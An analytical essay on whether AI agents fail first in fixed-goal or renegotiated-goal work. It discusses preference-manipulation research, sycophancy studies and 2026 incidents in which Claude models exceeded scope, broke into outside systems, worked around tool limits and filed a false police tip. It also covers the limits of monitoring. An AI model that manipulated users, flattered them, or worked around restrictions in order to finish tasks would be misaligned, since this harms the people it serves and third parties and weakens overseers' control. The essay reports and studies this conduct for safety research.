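Reward hacking usually exploits the measure of the principal's preferences without changing the preferences themselves. When the measure is the principal's approval, an agent can also do well by changing what the principal wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this problem using a mathematical framework in which the AI's actions can change the preferences used to judge it.

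Suppose the couple would come to rate a table at 8 out of 10 and an island at 6 if they thought it over by themselves, but a persuasive agent could bring them to rate the island at 9. If the agent's training rewarded final approval, it would learn to persuade them to choose the island. Judging the agent by the couple's original preferences would prevent that, but it would also hold them to what they thought on the first day, before they had seen any drawings. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whether the earlier or later self's preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that people would object to or made the AI too cautious to be useful.

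Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so average satisfaction would still look fine.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better.

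In a trust dispute, an AI's steering could decide whether the client settles with a sister or takes her to court. The client would tell the lawyer that they had changed their mind, and the lawyer would have to treat the new instruction as legitimate. A researcher counting goal revisions would count it too. Steering is therefore hard to distinguish from the ordinary changes of mind that make a goal unstable.

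A sycophantic model may only reinforce the view the user already holds. Sycophancy comes closer to steering the user when the model has its own reasons to prefer a particular answer. Anthropic includes "steering a human coworker" among the behaviours in a set of case studies of agents that act on their own motivations against a user's instructions. The case studies show that such steering can happen, but not how often.

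These failures should appear first in work that people keep renegotiating. A mathematician who asks for a proof of a stated theorem gives the agent almost nothing to influence, whereas a couple who meet with a design agent ten times give it ten opportunities to influence what they want. Each meeting also lets the couple notice errors. More contact with the principal should therefore make undetected errors less common and undue influence more common, and the argument from stability covers only the first effect.

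### The incidents of 2026

Most of the best-documented incidents come from developers and testers. In the most serious recent group, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise similar to the earlier ones. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the security safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

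Milder cases appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). Claude ran commands on a server it should not have used, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

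Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes one case in more detail. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form as if it might have information. Anthropic told the police more than 11 weeks later, and they found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

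| Cases | Did the principal's goal change? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four security incidents (seven runs) | No | The models pursued the exercise into real systems |
| AISI's test (9 of 43 runs) | No | The model went beyond the intended scope |
| Most of the October cases | Apparently not | Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given |
| The false police tip | No, but the goal was very open | Claude chose an example task that it should not have carried out |

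Anthropic calls the pattern behind most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is close to exploiting a proxy, because the principal wanted the task done within certain limits and the agent acted as though only finishing it mattered. None of the published descriptions involves a principal changing their mind, either on their own or because of the agent.

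The police tip shows that this kind of failure doesn't require long, intense optimisation, although the record appears at first to support the argument. The model only had to fill in a form, and it was a Haiku, Anthropic's smallest class of model. The instruction never changed, but it let the model choose its own task. A better explanation is that nobody had told the model which tasks were off limits.

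An agent can cause harm even after trying to give up its task. According to Anthropic, in one of the security incidents an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Giving the agent a way to stop, or a person to ask, might have prevented the incident without changing its goal.

### Would anyone notice the other failures?

The published incidents include only those that somebody found. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that this step flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

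That is reassuring about break-ins, but we can infer almost nothing from it about stale goals or steering, which needn't leave a web address behind. An agent might talk a client out of settling entirely through polite conversation. To recognize this, a reviewer would have to know what the client would otherwise have wanted.

Outsiders have doubts about detecting even failures under a fixed goal. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training.

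Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

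If developers can't reliably detect misalignment in high-stakes work with a stated goal, a lack of reported cases in work whose goal is renegotiated along the way is very weak evidence that such work is safe.

### Heavy use or high risk?

Incidents may cluster in fixed-goal work simply because agents do so much of it. Security tests are an extreme case, since developers run huge numbers of them and nearly always fix the goal in advance. If every test has a fixed goal, every incident in a test will involve a fixed goal, whatever caused the incident.

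Comparing incident rates corrects for the difference in how many tasks of each kind are delegated. Suppose agents do a million tasks with fixed goals and 50,000 with changing goals, and cause 100 incidents in the first group and 10 in the second. The rate is one in 10,000 for fixed goals and one in 5,000 for changing ones, so a task with a changing goal is twice as likely to go wrong. But about 91 percent of the incidents involve a fixed goal, so someone who knew of them only from newspapers would conclude that fixed goals were more dangerous.

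It is difficult to decide which runs to count when calculating an incident rate. Anthropic found three of the four security incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests. Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test the rate was 9 in 43, or about one in five, which is almost 5,000 times higher. This difference can't show how dangerous the models were, because the two rates were measured differently. AISI's runs all had internet access, whereas Anthropic included every run in which it thought access was possible. Anthropic's scan also missed some transcripts, and AISI counted any action outside the intended scope, not only break-ins.

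Even the AISI figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. Payroll agents don't start with permission to break into systems, whereas BTW Media points out that the exercises in Anthropic's incidents authorised intrusion and that the models pursued the objectives they had been given.

Failure rates on long and short tasks can be compared per task or per hour. If agents fail in 2 percent of 20-hour tasks and 0.1 percent of one-hour tasks, each long task is 20 times as risky as a short one but no riskier per hour. The argument from stability requires the hourly failure rate to rise during a task, as it should if an agent exploits a fixed proxy more the longer it works. Researchers could look for this rise by recording when the first unwanted action occurs in each run.

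A defender of the forecast can reply that it already accounts for heavy use. People delegate stable tasks first, so most early incidents will occur there, even if no task is riskier than another. This is a good answer for an insurer or a regulator who wants to know where to expect reports next year. But a defender who gives it abandons the claim that stable goals make agents more likely to fail, and should expect incidents to move into unsettled work as soon as people delegate more of it.

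Failures against a fixed goal are also easier to see. An investigator can compare the agent's actions with rules that a tester has written down, but may have nothing to compare them with when the goal is still forming. If investigators noticed half of all proxy failures but only one in 20 cases of steering, the published record would contain ten proxy failures for every case of steering, even if both were equally common.

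Laboratory experiments partly avoid this problem. Carroll and colleagues knew what their simulated users wanted before the model influenced them, and Cheng and colleagues could compare people who had talked to different models. Such studies can establish that steering happens, but not how often it happens in a law office or a design studio, because the researchers chose the users, the topics and the models.

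To find out where misaligned autonomy would appear first, researchers would have to take a random sample of delegated tasks and ask the principals what they wanted before the work began and again at the end. Where the answer had changed, an independent reviewer could look for the reason in the conversation. Including some tasks done without an AI would help, because kitchen designers and lawyers influence their clients too. The researchers could then report all three failures per task and per hour, for goals that changed and goals that didn't. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.
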